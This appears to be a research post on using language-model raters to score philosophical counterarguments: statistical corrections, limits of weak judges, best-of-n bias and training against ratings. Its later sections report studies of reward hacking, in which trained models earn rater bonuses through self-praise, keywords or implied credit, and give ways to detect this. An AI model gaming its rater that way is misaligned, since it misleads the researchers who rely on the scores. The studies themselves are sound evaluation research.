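*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the corrected result is valid however bad the rater is, although poor ratings make it less precise. But the sample has to be random. If an expert picks the counterarguments whose ratings look suspicious, the average gap will be too large.

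The model's ratings also have to be independent of the expert ratings in the sample. Rated examples are scarce in LMCA, so once an expert has rated 100 new counterarguments, researchers may want to put them into the prompt as examples. The rater would then do unusually well on those 100, and the correction would be too small for the other 460. Researchers could instead use half of the new ratings as examples and the other half for the correction.

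Another approach is to estimate how often the rater wrongly accepts a text and how often it wrongly rejects one, and to include both rates in the calculation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this and lets the rates differ between parts of the data. With LMCA, long essays could then have different error rates from one-line claims, which may be easier to judge. The drawback is that the rater only accepts or rejects each text instead of giving it a graded score.

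### How much expert work the model can save

How far the correction reduces the number of expert ratings needed depends on the correlation between the model's ratings and the expert's. The table shows how many expert ratings used alone are equivalent to one expert rating used with the correction, assuming the model's and the expert's ratings have the same spread.

| Correlation | Simple correction | Correction with the best weight |
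|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| 0.70 | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| 0.85 | 3.33 | 3.60 |

At a correlation of 0.45, which is possible if the counterarguments are all of similar quality, the simple correction is worse than averaging the expert's 100 ratings alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) avoids this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the model's ratings, from 0, which gives the expert's average alone, to 1, which gives the simple correction. With the best weight, each expert rating counts for at most 1 / (1 − *r*²) ratings used alone, where *r* is the correlation. Even a rater at LMCA's estimated ceiling of 0.85 would therefore save less than three quarters of the expert's work.

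Dorner and colleagues proved a stricter limit for raters that are no better than the models they rate. In that case no unbiased correction can do better than doubling the number of expert ratings, however many texts the model rates. The proof assumes that:

- both the expert and the rater score each text as a success or a failure
- the expert rates a random sample
- the rater agrees with the expert at least half the time, but no more often than the generator succeeds

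For example, suppose 90 of a generator's 100 counterarguments succeed, and the rater is also right about 90 of them. If its ten mistakes are all good counterarguments that it rejects, it rejects 20 in total, of which only ten deserve it. The squared correlation is only 0.44, even though the rater is right 90 per cent of the time, because its mistakes are as common as the failures it has to find. Each expert rating is then worth 1.8.

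Dorner and colleagues extend the result to raters that give graded scores, at least for prediction-powered inference. The theorem still requires the expert's verdicts to be success or failure, so it doesn't directly cover LMCA's ratings. It also may not apply to current generators. For example, the third assumption is false if an expert considers only 40 per cent of a generator's counterarguments successful and the rater agrees with the expert 80 per cent of the time. But the assumption becomes true as generators improve, unless raters improve as quickly.

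In their experiments on general knowledge questions and chatbot replies, the gain stayed below two even for some models weaker than the judge. The exception was Llama 2-7B, which was far weaker. They also suggest getting around the limit by finding tasks where judging is much easier than doing.

### A generator that is stronger than its rater

Judging an answer is easier than producing one for some problems. It is hard to find values that make a long logical formula true, but easy to check a proposed solution. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a similar gap for facts, since people can often recognise a name they couldn't recall. It also cites evidence that models can prefer a stronger model's answers to their own without being able to write answers as good. If counterarguments are also easier to judge than to write, a weaker model can still be a useful rater.

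In an early test at OpenAI, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), researchers trained models to summarise texts, to detect whether a summary had flaws, and to describe the flaws. To compare a model's writing with its judging, they had it write two summaries and choose the one it rated less flawed. If people rated the chosen summaries higher than the average summary, the model was better at judging than at writing. This was consistently true on summaries and on several artificial tasks, except where a model couldn't do the task at all.

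The experiment also compared noticing a flaw with describing it, which is closer to the difference between rating and writing counterarguments. The models were better at noticing flaws than describing them for summaries and logical formulas, but the reverse was true for addition and reading comprehension.

Newer tests are less encouraging, and suggest that judging an answer may not be much easier than producing one, though it doesn't seem to be harder. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares three tasks on the same difficult questions: choosing the right answer from a list, saying whether a single answer is right, and producing an answer. Choosing from a list was much easier than the other two, but checking a single answer was almost as hard as producing one, and smaller models were worse at checking. LMCA's rater also assesses a single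 text, but it can compare that text with the rated examples, which may make its task a little more like choosing. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that, contrary to an earlier study, models did no worse at evaluating answers than at answering questions.

The two replies about Aunt Dahlia suggest why the answer could differ between good and bad counterarguments. The successful reply explains where the "ought" is hidden, and a rater that would never have thought of this can still follow the explanation. To reject the failed reply, the rater has to find the flaw without help, which amounts to writing a counterargument to the counterargument, and Claude Opus 4 didn't manage to do this.

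If that is typical, a weak rater will recognise many of a strong generator's good arguments but miss its subtle mistakes, and so rate its arguments too highly. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading criticism of a good text may be indistinguishable from a good criticism of a bad one. Their human raters agreed on which of two criticisms was better only about 75 per cent of the time, no more often than they agreed on the summaries.

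Long arguments make this worse. Cooper and colleagues mention the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which one of many steps is wrong but nobody can find it, and consider this problem at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere. They included the clarity rating partly for this reason. But an argument can be clear at every step and still be too long for a weak rater to check.

One possible remedy is to help the rater by adding a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies weak models that judge debates between stronger ones. For LMCA, a second strong model could defend the position against the new counterargument, and the rater would read both arguments. A defender would probably have pointed out that Aunt Dahlia's belief is only a belief. But it could also persuade a weak rater to reject a good objection, so researchers would have to use expert-rated counterarguments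 to check that the defence makes the ratings more accurate.

### Keeping the best-rated draft

A generator can write several counterarguments to a position and keep the one with the highest rating. This improves quality, but it also selects for the rater's mistakes, because a draft can rank first by being overrated.

In the invented example below, a generator's drafts have an average quality of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The rater's errors are independent of quality, average zero, and have a standard deviation of 0.20. The ratings therefore have a standard deviation of √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.25, and only 36 per cent of their variance comes from quality. (The figures assume bell curves and ignore the limits of the scale.)

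| Drafts per position | Rating of the chosen draft | Its true quality | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The rater has no bias with only one draft. With 16 drafts, it overrates the chosen one by 0.28, although its errors haven't changed. More drafts still help, so the method suits someone who only wants a good counterargument. But it would be misleading to report 0.79 as the generator's score, or to compare it with the score of a generator that wrote one draft.

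Rating the winning draft again with the same model doesn't remove the errors the model makes every time. It is safer to choose the draft with one rater and score it with another that makes different mistakes, or to have an expert rate a sample of the winners.

### Training on the ratings

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many texts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write texts like those that scored well. This training makes the model write more drafts that exploit the rater's mistakes, whereas selection can only find those mistakes among drafts the model happens to write. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites earlier work in which training against a learned scorer improved true quality up to a point and then reduced it.

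*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* proposes training models with the fine-tuned rater's ratings as a natural next step, to see whether this improves their arguments. It also identifies reward hacking as a likely major challenge, because there are probably many ways to exploit a rater's weaknesses. The paper reports no attempt at this training yet, so the best evidence comes from experiments with rubrics in other fields.

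Wang and colleagues built a rater with a known weakness. One model scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the combined score. In six of eight experiments, the combined score kept rising while the normal score stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never learned to earn the bonus. The table shows how the models trained on health questions did on a separate set of health questions.

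| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Normal score only | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for blessing phrases | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

Every bonus reduced the benefit of training, and the bonus for self-praise left the model worse than it was before training. The bonuses were large and artificial, so a real rater's biases may do less damage or do it more slowly.

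The timing is more relevant to LMCA. A model exploited a feature sooner if the feature already tended to occur in good answers. When trained to follow instructions, the model began to exploit certain words around step 116 and self-praise only around step 478. Early in training, successful answers contained the words slightly more often than failed ones did, but contained self-praise less often. In LMCA, long and careful counterarguments are usually strong, so a generator could learn to imitate their length and manner early on.

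Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used raters without planted weaknesses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own checklist of criteria. The rater was either GPT-4o-mini, which is fairly weak, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three leading models from different companies checked the same answers. The researchers counted how often all three checkers rejected the credit that the rater had newly given the model for a criterion.

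| Rater used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Eventually, most of the new credit the weak rater gave was undeserved. The stronger rater made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many. In about a third of all cases, the rater gave credit for something that the answer only implied or left out. LMCA's human raters are also tempted to give vague counterarguments this kind of credit, which suggests that a generator trained on LMCA ratings could learn to hint at good objections without making them.

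Even after the model was trained with a better rater, GPT-OSS-120B, judges that used the checklists preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, because the checklists mostly rewarded including more material. LMCA's rubric is better in this respect because its overall rating accounts for errors and irrelevant material, but a generator could still learn to list as many objections as possible.

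### Noticing reward hacking

The training score can't reveal reward hacking, because it rises whether the answers improve or the model learns to exploit the rater. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore scores the same answers with a second, stronger model from another family. If the gap between the two scores widens during training, the model is probably learning to produce whatever the first rater scores highly. A constant gap may only mean that one rater gives higher scores. The test fails if both raters favor the same things. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, some models that had learned to exploit the bonus lost little on a general benchmark judged by another model, perhaps because that judge had the same preference.

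Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second rater. They had the model answer with the checklist in its prompt, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the checklist. This likelihood rises as the model learns to do what the checklist asks without being prompted. Its correlations with the checkers' scores were 0.91 to 0.97, and it stopped rising at about the same time as they did. However, it measures how well a model has learned to follow the checklist, so it would miss problems the checklist leaves out.

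For conceptual arguments, there is no good substitute for occasional expert ratings. A correction measured before training can be wrong afterwards, because the rater's error can change. Suppose the rater overrates a generator by 0.10 before training and by 0.25 afterwards, and the average rating rises from 0.45 to 0.65. The true average has risen from 0.35 to 0.40, but subtracting the old 0.10 would give 0.55. An expert could rate 50 new counterarguments at each of five points during training in about 21 to 63 hours, and see roughly when higher ratings from the model stopped reflecting better arguments.

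Researchers can also make the rater harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at every step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. For LMCA, varying the model rater and the rated examples may make more sense, because the overall rating depends on the whole rubric. *RubricArmor* instead repairs weaknesses in the rubric before training. That could help with the rule that lets a generator list many objections, but not with a rater that misunderstands an argument.

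### Argument writing in the Conceptual Reasoning Index

When Cooper and colleagues introduced the index on 12 August 2026, it did not include argument writing. They hoped to add argument writing later and said they would update the index as new benchmarks came out.

Adding writing to an index would require deciding whether to keep the same rater, because an index has to compare models released years apart. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that when the judge changes, scores for single texts are likely to change more than comparisons between texts. Keeping the same rater would avoid this, but new generators would soon be stronger than the rater. Replacing it would mean rating the old counterarguments again. With 20 generators, 560 positions and three runs for each text, that would take 33,600 ratings, plus a new expert sample for any generator whose old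 sample was no longer available.
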